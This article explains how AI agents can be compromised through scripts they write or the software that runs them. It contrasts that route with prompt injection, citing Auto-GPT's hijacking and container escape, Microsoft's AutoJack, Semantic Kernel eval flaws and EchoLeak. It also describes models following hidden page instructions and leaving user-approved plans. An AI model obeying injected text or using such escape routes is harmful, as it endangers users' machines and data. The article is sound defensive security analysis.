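# When an AI agent's own code is the way in: compromise through generated and executed code without a change in the agent's goal

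## How an agent turns a request into running code

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Many of these actions are code. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a web page may never learn that the model wrote a small program to do it, or that a computer, possibly their own, ran that program. Small programs have mistakes in them, and so does the software that runs them. Some of these mistakes let whoever controls text that the program handles decide what the computer does next.

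In a compromise through generated code, an attacker takes control of a machine through a flaw in code that the agent wrote, or in the software that runs that code. This happens under unchanged intent, meaning that the agent is still doing the user's task and has not taken on another from anything it read. The attack does not require prompt injection, the better-known attack on agents, in which a model follows text from an outsider as if it were an instruction from its user or developer.

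### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent produces text and nothing else. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a structured request, a separate program performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a matching account of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sequence runs as follows:

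1. The agent's software builds a prompt out of the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model generates output from that prompt. The output is either an answer for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments.
3. If the output is a tool call, the software extracts the arguments and runs the operation. It might fetch a page or start a command.
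4. The software appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces an answer in place of a tool call.

Bolin's example is a request to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model responds with a tool call containing a command that prints the file, to be run in a shell (the program that carries out typed commands). Codex runs the command and adds the file's text to the next prompt. An agent can make hundreds of such calls before it answers one request.

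The prompt therefore fills up with material that the user did not write, which makes prompt injection possible. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explain that language models do not distinguish instructions from other text in their input. A model asked to summarise a website can treat an imperative sentence on the page as a command.

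Much less information flows from the tools to the model. Anthropic points out that Claude never receives a tool's implementation, only the developer's description of the tool and the result it returns. A model that fills in an argument called "city" has no information about whether the software will look the name up in a list or paste it into a program and run that program, unless the description mentions it.

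### Where generated code appears

Generated code is any script, command, query or expression that the model writes while doing a task. The execution mechanism is the software that runs it: an interpreter for a script, a shell for a command, a database engine for a query, or an application's evaluation function for an expression.

An agent may run code even when its task is only to read the web. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) introduced search and page-fetching tools that, by default, have Claude write and run code to filter web content before the model reads it. Filtering shortens the input, since whole HTML files are long and most of their content is irrelevant to the question. Across two benchmarks, it raised performance by an average of 11% and cut input by 24%. On BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find deliberately obscure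 facts online, the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 model rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Developers therefore have good reason to leave filtering on, and they don't have to request the code execution it uses. The service provisions it automatically in the versions that filter, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, so agents that read the web with this product often run code too.

Coding agents rely heavily on shell commands. The shell tool in Codex takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a way of restricting coding agents, sorts the effects of their tools into reading files, writing files and running shell commands. It treats running shell commands as the broadest category, because an unrestricted command can also read and write files and do much more.

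To answer a data analysis question such as "which five countries had the highest sales?", an agent writes a database query or a few lines of Python that sort a table. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an internal workflow in which a third-party library used a model to translate questions into Python, which the application then ran.

The shortest form is easy to overlook because the model may contribute only one word. To demonstrate flaws in its own Semantic Kernel, an open-source framework for building agents, Microsoft (2026) built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool and supplies "Paris" as the city. In the flawed version, the framework then inserted that word into the text of a one-line Python function and evaluated the text to pick out the matching records. The framework thus made the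 word part of a program, although someone watching the conversation would not have thought the model was programming.

### A table cell containing 2+2

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that lists towns and the number of public libraries in each. The agent fetches the page and writes a script that reads the second column and adds it up. Most cells hold a plain number, but one holds the text 2+2, perhaps because the page's author counted the branches on each side of a river separately.

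The script can parse each cell in that column, converting a string of digits into a number and leaving anything else as text. Or it can evaluate each cell, passing the text to a function that treats it as an expression in a programming language and computes its value. Python has such a function, called eval. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, introduces it with a similar example, in which eval takes the text "2 + 2" and returns 4.

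| Text in the cell | A script that parses returns | A script that evaluates returns |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | the number 7 | the number 7 |
| 12 | the number 12 | the number 12 |
| 2+2 | the text "2+2" | the number 4 |

On the user's machine, the evaluating script runs an expression that the page's author wrote. It looks like the better script because it handles the unusual cell and produces the total the author intended. The agent received no instruction, kept its task throughout, and returns a correct summary. A developer who tried both scripts on ordinary pages would see no difference, because they behave differently only when a cell contains something other than a number.

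A search for hidden instructions would also find nothing on the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed about 15,000 prompt injections in web pages and server responses, counting only text that functions as an instruction to an automated model or agent. A cell that holds 2+2 correctly fails that test.

A function that evaluates Python expressions is dangerous because it accepts much more than arithmetic. An expression can also open a file or start another program. OpenMV's *Dynamic code*, a documentation page for programmers of small camera boards, warns that evaluated input can do "anything the calling script could do", and its example of the worst case is the deletion of every file on the device.

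The mistake is much older than language models. MITRE's *CWE-95*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has described it since 2006 under the name "eval injection". One of the entry's examples, a short script that reads a list of numbers and adds them up, is close to the library table. If someone types code in place of the numbers, the version that evaluates the list will execute that code, while the version that converts each item to an integer reports an error. MITRE now marks the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology, a rating it does not give to any of the programming languages it lists.

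A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not permit. A sink is a point where a program treats text as code or as a command. In the evaluating script, the sink is the call that turns the cell into a value. MITRE describes program-analysis tools as tracing paths from sources, where input enters, to sinks, a term the tools use somewhat more broadly. Remote code execution means that an outsider gets a machine to run code of the outsider's choosing. The cell containing 2+2 is a small example of this, and it is harmless only because of the expression chosen.

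### The script and the execution mechanism

In the library example, the flaw is in the script that the agent wrote. Python correctly ran the evaluation that the script called for. Alt and colleagues list this among the risks of ordinary, well-meant use, warning that code from a language model may contain known or unknown security vulnerabilities and may rely on outdated libraries.

In a variant of this example, the agent writes no script and instead passes each cell to a ready-made table tool, as an argument called "value". The tool's author used an evaluating function to turn text into numbers. The result is 4 again, but this time the agent did nothing careless, because it followed the tool's description when it copied each cell into the field. The flaw is in the execution mechanism, as it is in the hotel finder. Microsoft states explicitly that the model behaved as designed and that the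 vulnerability lay in how the framework and its tools trusted the data the model passed to them. Microsoft's demonstration started from a malicious prompt, so it is not a case of unchanged intent. But the evaluating step had no information about where a city name came from, and it would have run the same way on one that the agent copied in good faith from a web page.

Who can repair a flaw depends on where it is. Microsoft fixed the hotel-search flaw in version 1.39.4 of Semantic Kernel's Python package, so every developer who installs that version or a later one gets the repair. No release can fix a script that an agent writes for one task and discards minutes later. The agent's next script for the same task may not have the flaw, or may have a different one, because many generative models can produce different outputs from the same input, as Alt and colleagues note in another context. For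 example, an agent could parse the library table in one script and evaluate it as code in the next.

It is not always clear whether a flaw lies in the script or in the mechanism that runs it. In the analytics workflow that NVIDIA examined, a crafted request led the model to write harmful Python. The library tried to filter out dangerous operations but missed some, and the application ran whatever got through in its own environment. NVIDIA emphasizes that last step, arguing that developers should treat generated code as untrusted input. On that view, an application that runs generated code without isolation is flawed even when the code is harmless.

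### Privileges and damage

The operating system gives each running program, called a process, a set of privileges, usually those of the account that started it. Code that enters through a sink runs in the process that contains the sink, or in a new one started by that process, and normally has the same privileges. The same text in the table cell could therefore have very different consequences, depending on the privileges of the process that contains the sink.

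An agent's script may run on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account. According to *Authority Is Not a String*, an unrestricted shell command there can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a code project's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges. Microsoft (2026) showed that in the AutoJack attack, a web-summarising agent opens a page and a command chosen by the attacker runs under the developer's account. MITRE adds that the actions of injected code often go unlogged.

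At the other end, the script runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes running code can reach. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that a malicious skill reaches far less when it runs under file and network isolation than when it runs with the user's privileges. If the library script ran in an empty sandbox with no network connection, a hostile cell could still falsify the total, because the script itself produces the total, but it could not read the user's passwords, because they would not be in the sandbox.

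A single agent's tools may run under different limits. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool Codex provides, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The same text can therefore do almost nothing when it arrives through one tool, but anything the user's account allows when it arrives through another.

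## Two web-summarising agents, one redirected by a page and one not

In June 2023 a security firm showed that Auto-GPT, an early agent, could run an attacker's code after a user asked it to summarise a web page. Three years later Microsoft published AutoJack, a demonstration in which the same request also led to the attacker running a program of their choice on the user's machine. Text on the page made Auto-GPT's model drop the summary and do something else, whereas the agent in AutoJack summarised the page as asked and the takeover happened in other software on the same computer.

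### Auto-GPT and the instructions on the page

Auto-GPT is a command-line program that takes a broad goal from the user and has a language model break it into steps. In version 0.4.2, the model could use twenty commands by default, including ones to browse a website, write a file and run Python code.

Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes a web page with instructions hidden from human visitors. When Auto-GPT opened the page to summarise it, the model (GPT-4) followed those instructions and ran code that the page supplied. This is goal hijacking, a prompt injection that makes the agent pursue the attacker's task instead of the user's. The firm reached a success rate above 90% after about a day of refining the text. It does not give the number of attempts, so the figure is rough, but the attack clearly worked repeatedly.

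Positive Security found it easy to persuade the model but hard to get it to follow specific instructions without mistakes. One reason was that Auto-GPT's browsing command gave the main model a summary of each page instead of its text, so the exact wording was lost. Positive Security found two ways to get text through the summary intact. It also found that plain instructions worked better than instructions with an invented reason.

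The attempts with invented reasons failed. One version of the page claimed that its contents were encoded and offered a script to decode them. The model tended to ignore the script and write its own, which fetched the page and tried to decode it. Another version claimed that visitors needed a supplied script to get access. The model responded with an unrelated, thoroughly commented program showing how to fetch a page in Python.

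The attacker's attempts failed because the supplied code did not run. But the user had asked only for a summary, and a false statement on a page was enough to make the agent write a program that handled the attacker's content. The agent's goal had barely changed, since the model was still trying to read the page. Positive Security reports no flaw in these scripts and no attempt to exploit them, so they are evidence that a page can prompt an agent to write code, but not that the code would have been exploitable.

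GPT-4 also edited some of the code it received. The firm's early script only downloaded a second script and passed its text to Python's eval function. Sometimes the model changed the early script so that it printed the second script instead of running it. At other times it tried to replace eval with literal_eval, which accepts plain values such as numbers and lists but does not run code. The same substitution would have made the evaluating script in the library example safe.

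The model rejected eval, but it never rejected an equally dangerous way of starting the downloaded code that Positive Security tried instead. The firm's explanation is that the training data contained many warnings about eval, and that the model had learned to avoid the function without understanding the danger. These were informal trials with one model from 2023, and they don't establish what the model understood.

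### What the user approved

By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command before running it. The attack therefore needed either the user's approval or "continuous mode", in which Auto-GPT ran every command without asking.

A user could also approve several commands in advance, and Positive Security's demonstration relied on this. The model outlines a three-step plan, a trusting user approves the steps together, and Auto-GPT then opens the page. After reading the instructions there, the model stops following the plan, but the user's approval still covers its next commands. The firm warns that the model's statements about its future actions were unreliable even without an attacker, since Auto-GPT often ran a web search after an error and could get sidetracked.

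The approval screen also had a flaw. Auto-GPT used coloured text to distinguish kinds of system message, but the model's output could contain control codes that changed the colour. An attacker might have used these codes to forge a message telling the user to approve the next few commands, though the firm only managed to turn a line of text green. Version 0.4.3 fixed the flaw.

### From the container to the host

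Auto-GPT used Docker to run Python code from the model inside a container, a type of sandbox with its own set of files. Two flaws, each affecting a different way of installing Auto-GPT, let code in the container take over the host, the computer on which the container runs.

The first flaw affected users who downloaded the project's source and started it from there, which the official instructions did not recommend. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, code in the container could rewrite the file Docker used to set up the container, because the file was accessible there without write protection. The new settings took effect the next time the user started Auto-GPT. The entry gives the flaw a severity of 8.1 out of 10.

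Other users ran Auto-GPT directly on the host. In this setup, only the model's Python code ran in a temporary container, without access to files outside its workspace. Positive Security remarks that this isolated the code better than the Docker version did. But version 0.4.1 added a command that saved the model's code to a file before running it, under a name the model also supplied. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) explains that Auto-GPT did not check this name. A name that pointed outside the workspace could overwrite part of Auto-GPT's own program, which would then run on the host, outside any container, the next time Auto-GPT started.

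Positive Security reported the first flaw on 14 June 2023 and the second on 20 June, a day after the release that introduced it. Version 0.4.3 fixed both on 28 June, but two problems remained. Auto-GPT had an optional allowlist of permitted shell commands and an optional blocklist of forbidden ones, and the firm saw no easy way to make either reliable while Auto-GPT accepted full shell syntax. It also saw no reliable way to prevent the prompt injection itself.

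Auto-GPT is a case of goal hijacking, but the step from the container to the host exploited two ordinary flaws in the execution mechanism, and neither depended on the hijacking. Any code in the container could write to the setup file, including a script that the agent wrote for its intended task and that evaluated content from a page. The unchecked file name resembles the city name in Microsoft's hotel finder.

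### AutoJack and the page's own JavaScript

AutoGen is a Microsoft Research framework for building multi-agent systems. The AutoJack flaw was in AutoGen Studio, a graphical interface built on AutoGen where developers assemble agents, attach tools and try them out. Microsoft describes Studio as a research prototype whose default settings favour quick experiments over security.

To test the attack, the researchers built a small application called Web Content Summarizer. The user enters a web address, and the application asks an AutoGen agent to summarise the page. The agent opens the page on the developer's machine, in a browser with no visible window. AutoGen Studio is running on the same machine.

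The attacker's page contained JavaScript, which the agent's browser ran, as browsers normally do. The script connected to AutoGen Studio and sent a request to start a program. Within seconds of the page loading, the Windows calculator appeared on the developer's desktop, a harmless stand-in for any program an attacker might choose to run. Microsoft specifies that the Studio process, not the browser or the agent, launched the calculator under the developer's account.

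The agent, meanwhile, retrieved and summarised the content as designed. The attack worked because the agent opened the page in a browser that ran scripts, so the page did not need to contain anything addressed to the model. A model better at resisting injected instructions would have made the attack on Auto-GPT harder, but it would have made no difference here once the page was open.

AutoJack is weaker evidence about generated code, though, because the agent wrote none of the code that ran. The attacker wrote the JavaScript and chose the command, and AutoGen Studio started the program. The agent only decided to open the page, so the demonstration doesn't show how often agents write exploitable scripts. The flaw was in software running alongside the agent, which the agent's browser could reach.

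Whether the agent's intent stays unchanged also depends on how it reaches the page. It does if the user asks for a summary of the attacker's page, as in the demonstration. Microsoft notes that a prompt injection in something the agent read earlier could also send it there, in which case the agent has already followed an outsider's instruction before the page loads. Microsoft's prompt injection filter might catch that earlier instruction, but it does not intercept the JavaScript that runs afterwards.

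### Three weaknesses in AutoGen Studio

The script needed three weaknesses in a row. The first involves localhost, the name a computer uses for itself on a network. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference page for web developers, classes localhost as a loopback address, which only programs on the same device can reach. Developers often run tools at such addresses without the protections they would give a public website, because they assume that anything able to connect must belong to the user.

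A web browser complicates this assumption because it runs code from strangers on the user's own device. Browsers therefore attach a label called the origin to certain connections, which names the site whose page opened them. AutoGen Studio accepted only connections whose origin was localhost. If a hostile site open in an ordinary browser tab tried to connect, the origin would name that site and Studio would refuse the connection.

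Microsoft says this check failed because the agent's browser runs on the developer's machine, so whatever it loads takes on the identity of localhost. This explanation is incomplete. A person's browser also runs on that machine, yet Microsoft says that browser would send the hostile site's name. The page in the demonstration also had an outside address, and Microsoft does not explain why its connection carried an acceptable label. The demonstration does show that the check failed to stop the page.

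The second weakness was missing authentication. AutoGen Studio could require a login, and a single component enforced it for most of the application. That component skipped the code that handles the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The developers expected the MCP code to do its own check, but it never did. A developer who had switched on the login was still exposed, with no sign that anything was wrong.

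The third weakness was that the MCP code took the command to run from the connection request. This code normally has to start programs, since an MCP tool often runs as a separate program on the developer's machine. But Studio had no allowlist for these programs, so it would start any program named in the request.

Two code changes fixed the second and third weaknesses. First, MCP connections now go through the same login check as the rest of the application. Second, the connection request no longer contains the command. A separate, earlier step stores the command on the server under a random identifier, the connection supplies only that identifier, and Studio refuses any identifier it does not recognise. If a developer has not configured a login, only the second change provides protection.

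Microsoft recommends authenticating every service that can control a machine, whatever the claimed origin of a connection, instead of relying on an origin check. It also recommends an allowlist of programs that may run as MCP tools, and separate accounts or containers for the agent and the developer. It does not describe a separate fix for the origin check.

### Who had the flawed version

The maintainers made these changes on 11 March 2026, according to a copy of AutoGen's change log at Morph. In its account, published on 18 June, Microsoft states that the flawed code was "never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release". Most developers install Python software from PyPI, a public repository. Microsoft inspected version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and found no MCP code in it.

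That is true of stable releases only. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, downloaded two pre-release versions from PyPI and found that both contained the flawed code, which lacked authentication and took the command from the request. Python's installer skips pre-releases unless a developer asks for one, so a plain installation was never at risk. Developers who did ask for one had a vulnerable version, and because PyPI offered no repaired version in June 2026, they had to get the corrected source from GitHub.

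The later of the two pre-releases dates from 23 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics for *autogenstudio*, so it had been available for almost eight months when the maintainers fixed the source code. The Hacker News says Microsoft reported no attacks using the flaw outside its own research.

### Localhost as a trust boundary

A trust boundary separates input that a program accepts without checking from input that it checks. Microsoft argues that localhost can no longer be a trust boundary on a machine where an agent browses the open web. It expects to find the same combination in other agent software: a powerful local service, a check based on localhost or origin, and an agent that opens arbitrary pages.

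OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes a similar flaw in GPT Researcher, a research agent that people run on their own machines. Its interface, much like AutoGen Studio's, required no login and accepted an MCP configuration containing a command. A hostile page could use it to run commands as soon as the victim opened the page. The attack works even when no agent is doing the browsing, which suggests that the unprotected local service is the main problem. A browsing agent increases the risk by opening pages that its user never sees.

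In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) recorded a related gap in MCP's Python software kit. One of the kit's ways of accepting connections, already deprecated, did not check the origin, and developers had no setting to restrict it. MCP's documentation does advise servers to check origins. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns an MCP server that had no setting for permitted hosts until version 0.25.0. The setting allows every host by default so that existing installations keep working, and the server prints a warning when it starts.

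Browser makers have also begun to defend this boundary. Chrome already asked for permission before a public page could send ordinary requests to a local address. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) set out a plan to extend this to WebSockets, the type of connection AutoJack used. Visualware, which makes network-testing software, confirms that the change arrived with Chrome 147 in April 2026 and applies to other browsers built on the same code, but that Firefox and Safari did not yet enforce it. Whether such a prompt would stop an attack like AutoJack depends on which browser the agent uses and how that browser handles the prompt when it runs without a window and nobody is there to answer.

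Some developer tools have instead given their browsers more power. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, reports on flaws that the firm Forever Security found in the built-in browsers of five tools: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Each tool had given its browser abilities that an ordinary browser would never allow a web page, and in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop the flaws exposed local files. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report also serves as advertising, although Cornelißen judges the technical details well documented. According to the firm, the flaws in Codex and VS Code were still unfixed at the end of October 2026.

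## How this differs from prompt injection that changes the agent's goal

Three questions separate attacks like the one on Auto-GPT, which changed the agent's task, from attacks like AutoJack, which left it alone:

1. Did the agent's task change?
2. Did outside text, meaning text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, choose what the model wrote?
3. Did the harm need a flaw outside the model? A script counts as outside the model even if the model wrote it, because other software runs it.

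| Case | Task changed? | Outside text chose the model's output? | Flaw outside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | Yes | Yes | Not to run code in the container, but yes to reach the host |
| AutoJack | No, if the user asked for that page | No, the model only asked to open the page | Yes, three weaknesses in AutoGen Studio |
| Semantic Kernel hotel search | Yes in Microsoft's demonstration, which began with a malicious prompt | Yes, the city name | Yes, the framework evaluated the city name as code |
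| The cell containing 2+2 | No | No, unless the odd cell led the model to choose evaluation | Yes, the script evaluated the cell |

The 2+2 cell did no harm, so its last entry describes what a hostile expression in the same cell would need.

Goal hijacking can succeed without any flaw outside the model. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives a simplified version of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction. When the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it instead sends earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. In this version, every tool works as intended, and the only failure is that the model treats part of an email as an instruction.

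### When an outsider shapes one argument

An attacker can influence an agent's actions without changing its goal. Suppose a user asks for hotels in the city that is hosting a conference, and the agent copies the city's name from the conference's web page. The page's author has chosen one argument of one tool call, but the task has not changed, and the user wanted the agent to copy the name. If the search tool evaluates the argument as code, the page's author can run code on the machine, but if the tool only looks the name up in a list, a malicious name returns no hotels.

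The model has some chance of stopping this attack, since a hostile "city name" would not look like a city and a careful model might decline to pass it on. It has less chance with the library table because the script may read the cells without the model seeing them, in which case the model can only take precautions when it writes the script.

A model that does read the page first may be influenced by it in a less obvious way. It may notice the cell with 2+2 and choose a function that evaluates expressions because that function handles such cells. The page's author has then affected the code without writing an instruction or any of the script. Something similar happened when Positive Security presented a page's content as encoded and GPT-4 wrote its own program to decode it.

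An attacker can also do harm through the arguments an agent passes to a tool, even when the software has no flaws. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests such as cleaning up old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them using a permission it is supposed to have. Removing a function that evaluates code would not prevent this, because the tool does not need one.

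### How OWASP divides the risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Three of its entries are relevant to these cases, and one attack can fall under all three. LLM01 and LLM05 are in its 2025 list for applications built on language models, and ASI05 is in a list for agents that OWASP (2025) published that December. Roughly, LLM01 covers the effect of outside text on the model, LLM05 covers a missing check between the model and the next program, and ASI05 covers the resulting execution of unsafe code.

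OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines prompt injection as input, including content from websites and files, that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This is broader than the usual sense of the term and doesn't require an attacker. In one of OWASP's examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI, and an applicant unaware of it triggers the check by using a model to improve a résumé. An older version, OWASP's *LLM01*, was narrower and described an attacker who gets the model to carry out the attacker's intentions.

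Even the broad definition does not clearly cover the library table. A script that adds up a column is the output the user wanted, and a model that has not read the cells would write the same script whatever they contained. The definition might cover a model that chose to evaluate the cells because it had seen the unusual one.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* fits better. It covers insufficient checking of a model's output before the output passes to other software. Its first example is output that goes straight into a shell or a function that runs it as code, as the city name did in Semantic Kernel. Another is output used to build a file path without being sanitized, much like the file name that Auto-GPT failed to check. OWASP lists exposure to indirect prompt injection among the conditions that can make the weakness worse, so the weakness can exist without injection. In one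 of its scenarios, a software company generates code with a model and the code contains ordinary vulnerabilities, although no attacker gave the model instructions.

OWASP's main advice under LLM05 is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to other software. This works well for a city name, because the hostile text is already in the output when it is checked. With the library script, the output is a short program that adds up a column, and the hostile text arrives later from the page. A check on the output would have to flag the call that evaluates that text.

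Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's agentic list, explains ASI05 (Unexpected Code Execution) as agents generating or running unsafe code "as part of a task", which includes flawed code written without malicious intent. Goal hijacking has a separate entry, ASI01. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, illustrates ASI01 with EchoLeak and ASI05 with Auto-GPT. But Auto-GPT's goal was hijacked too, so the entries overlap, and filing a report under ASI05 does not show whether the agent's goal had changed. An early OWASP draft of ASI05 listed the causes separately, with one item for injection that leads to attacker-defined code and another for exploitable code that the model produces through hallucination.

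Researchers who build on these lists can blur the boundary further. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) match all but one of the LLM entries to numbered weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue. They put code injection (CWE-94) under LLM01 (prompt injection), and improper escaping of output and unsafe loading of stored objects under LLM05. MITRE treats eval injection, the weakness in the library script, as a special case of code injection, so this mapping would count it as prompt injection even though no one had injected a prompt.

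OWASP published a new list of risks for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists improper output handling last of the ten, so "LLM05" refers to that weakness only in the 2025 edition.

### Four integrity properties

OWASP's entries name risks, whereas Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to define a secure agent in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They compare an agent to a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source prescribes, and computer scientists have proved this for one realistic C compiler. An agent likewise turns a request into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the tool calls into operations on a computer. Qu and colleagues argue that its execution should stay faithful to the user's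 intent throughout.

They trace attacks to untrusted data that the agent reads and untrusted tools that it runs. From these two sources they derive four properties that must all hold at once.

| Property | What it requires | An example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | An agent summarising an email obeys an order inside it to forward files |
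| Data Flow Integrity | Data passed to tools respects limits based on where it came from, and sensitive data does not reach unauthorised destinations | A debugging report emailed to a teammate includes secrets from a settings file |
| Judgment Integrity | Irrelevant content in untrusted data does not sway the agent's decisions | Self-praise in a paper leads a reviewing agent to rate it too highly |
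| Tool Integrity | Every component keeps to its declared interface and documented behaviour | An image-generating skill secretly reads the user's login key and sends it away |

Judgment Integrity has a formal definition. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the untrusted data the agent must read, and $J(q, d)$ the decision it reaches, such as a review score. Let $\delta$ be content added to the data that does not change the right answer. The property holds if, for every such addition,

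$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are sufficient because an agent does only three things: it reasons about data, builds tool calls, and has components carry them out. Judgment Integrity prevents an attacker from corrupting the reasoning. Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity prevent an attacker from making the agent choose the wrong call or fill it with the wrong data. Tool Integrity prevents the remaining attack, in which a component does more than it declares.

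### Where an honest but flawed script falls

In the library table example, one cell contains a hostile expression. The user asked for a summary, and the agent wrote and ran a script to produce it. Both actions trace back to the user's request, so Instruction Integrity appears to hold. In the paper's account of an agent's steps, the agent's action is the call that runs the script, and what happens inside the script belongs to execution. The hostile expression therefore doesn't count as a separate agent action, even though it came from the page.

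Judgment Integrity can also hold. Suppose the expression opens a file and then returns 4, the correct number for that row. The total is right and the summary is unchanged, so the two sides of the equation are equal even though a stranger's code has run.

Data Flow Integrity comes closer. Its definition begins by requiring that data respect limits based on its origin, and a developer could add the rule that text from a page must never reach an evaluating function. But the definition spells out only how to mark sensitive data, such as passwords and private records, and block calls that carry it to the wrong place. A library count is not sensitive, and the danger comes from where it enters. The definition also concerns the arguments of tool calls, and the cell may never appear in one if the script reads the page directly. If the injected code then stole a password, that would violate the property,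 but an enforcement system could detect the theft only by monitoring the inside of the running script.

The wording of Tool Integrity covers this case. It applies to a "skill, plugin, or script" and forbids, among other effects, reading unrelated files and "executing additional commands not required by the requested functionality". The evaluating script does both when a hostile cell contains instructions to do so. But the property was clearly meant for a different case, since the paper derives it from malicious third-party tools. The paper cites a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious skills in the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with community skills. It also cites an audit of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, though a vulnerable skill need not have a malicious author.

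Tool Integrity is harder to apply to generated code than to published skills, a difficulty the paper doesn't discuss. A published skill comes with a description, and a monitor can compare the skill's behaviour with it. A script that an agent has just written usually has no declared interface or documentation, so someone, or some program, would first have to work out what the script should be allowed to do, such as read one page and return one number.

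AutoJack fits the scheme less well. The agent's tool was a browser, and running a page's JavaScript is documented browser behaviour. AutoGen Studio, which started the attacker's program, played no part in producing the summary. On a strict reading, all four properties could hold and the attack could still succeed, because the paper's argument that they are sufficient covers only components that take part in the agent's own actions.

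### What existing defences cover

Qu and colleagues grade eleven defences on each of the four properties. "Full" means the defence provably enforces the property. "Partial" means it has a relevant mechanism, but an attacker could get past it because it relies on heuristics or handles only certain attacks. The grades are based on arguments about each system's design, not on attack experiments.

| Defence | Main method | Instruction | Data Flow | Judgment | Tool |
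|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Find injected instructions and remove them | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| TaskShield | Compare instructions and tool calls with the user's goal | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| DRIFT | Plan the tool calls in advance and watch for deviations | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Progent | Apply written policies to tool calls | Partial | Guaranteed only for what the policy specifies | None | None |
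| CaMeL | Derive the steps from the user's request and track data | Full | Full | None | None |
| NemoClaw | Run the agent in a sandbox | None | None | None | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Check actions before they run and replace risky skills | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Combine several measures, such as audits, rules and isolation | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

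The first six systems in the table defend agents in general. None of them covers Tool Integrity, because all six assume that tools behave as described. A flawed script violates that assumption even if it is not malicious. CaMeL has the best grades in the table, but they do not cover a component that misbehaves after the agent has called it correctly. The remaining five systems in the table were built for OpenClaw, where tools cannot be assumed to behave as described, and they provide only partial coverage.

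A defence with a partial grade may still be very useful, because the grades measure whether a guarantee exists and are a poor guide to how much damage the defence prevents. Qu and colleagues mark sandboxing down because a malicious skill can do hidden harm within the permissions it has. A flawed script can too, but a script that only adds up a column needs very few permissions, so an attacker can do little inside a tight sandbox.

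### What a detector has to work with

PromptArmor uses a language model to detect injected prompts, and PIA-Detection uses a smaller model trained for the same job. If the only hostile content on a page is an expression in a table, there is no injected instruction for either to detect. A detector might still flag the cell because program code looks out of place in a column of library counts, but it would not have found an injected prompt.

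Checks on the agent's plan have a similar problem. TaskShield checks whether a tool call serves the user's goal, and a call to run a script that adds up the column does serve it. DRIFT compares the agent's calls with a sequence planned from the user's request, and the agent follows that sequence. Both checks can pass while the script gives control to the page's author. The attack is visible in the script's text, which contains a call that evaluates text as code, and in the running process, which may open a file the task does not need.

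Some experimental evidence suggests that harmless requests weaken safeguards. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer on 300 tasks. Every task began with a harmless instruction, and the danger came from the agent's surroundings or from the consequences of carrying out the instruction. A task counted as harmful if the agent caused the harm in at least one of three runs. By this measure, most agents caused harm in more than 90% of tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0%. The rates fell substantially when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious. A safety prompt and a defence called MirrorGuard gave only limited protection, and the models' own safeguards mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely later.

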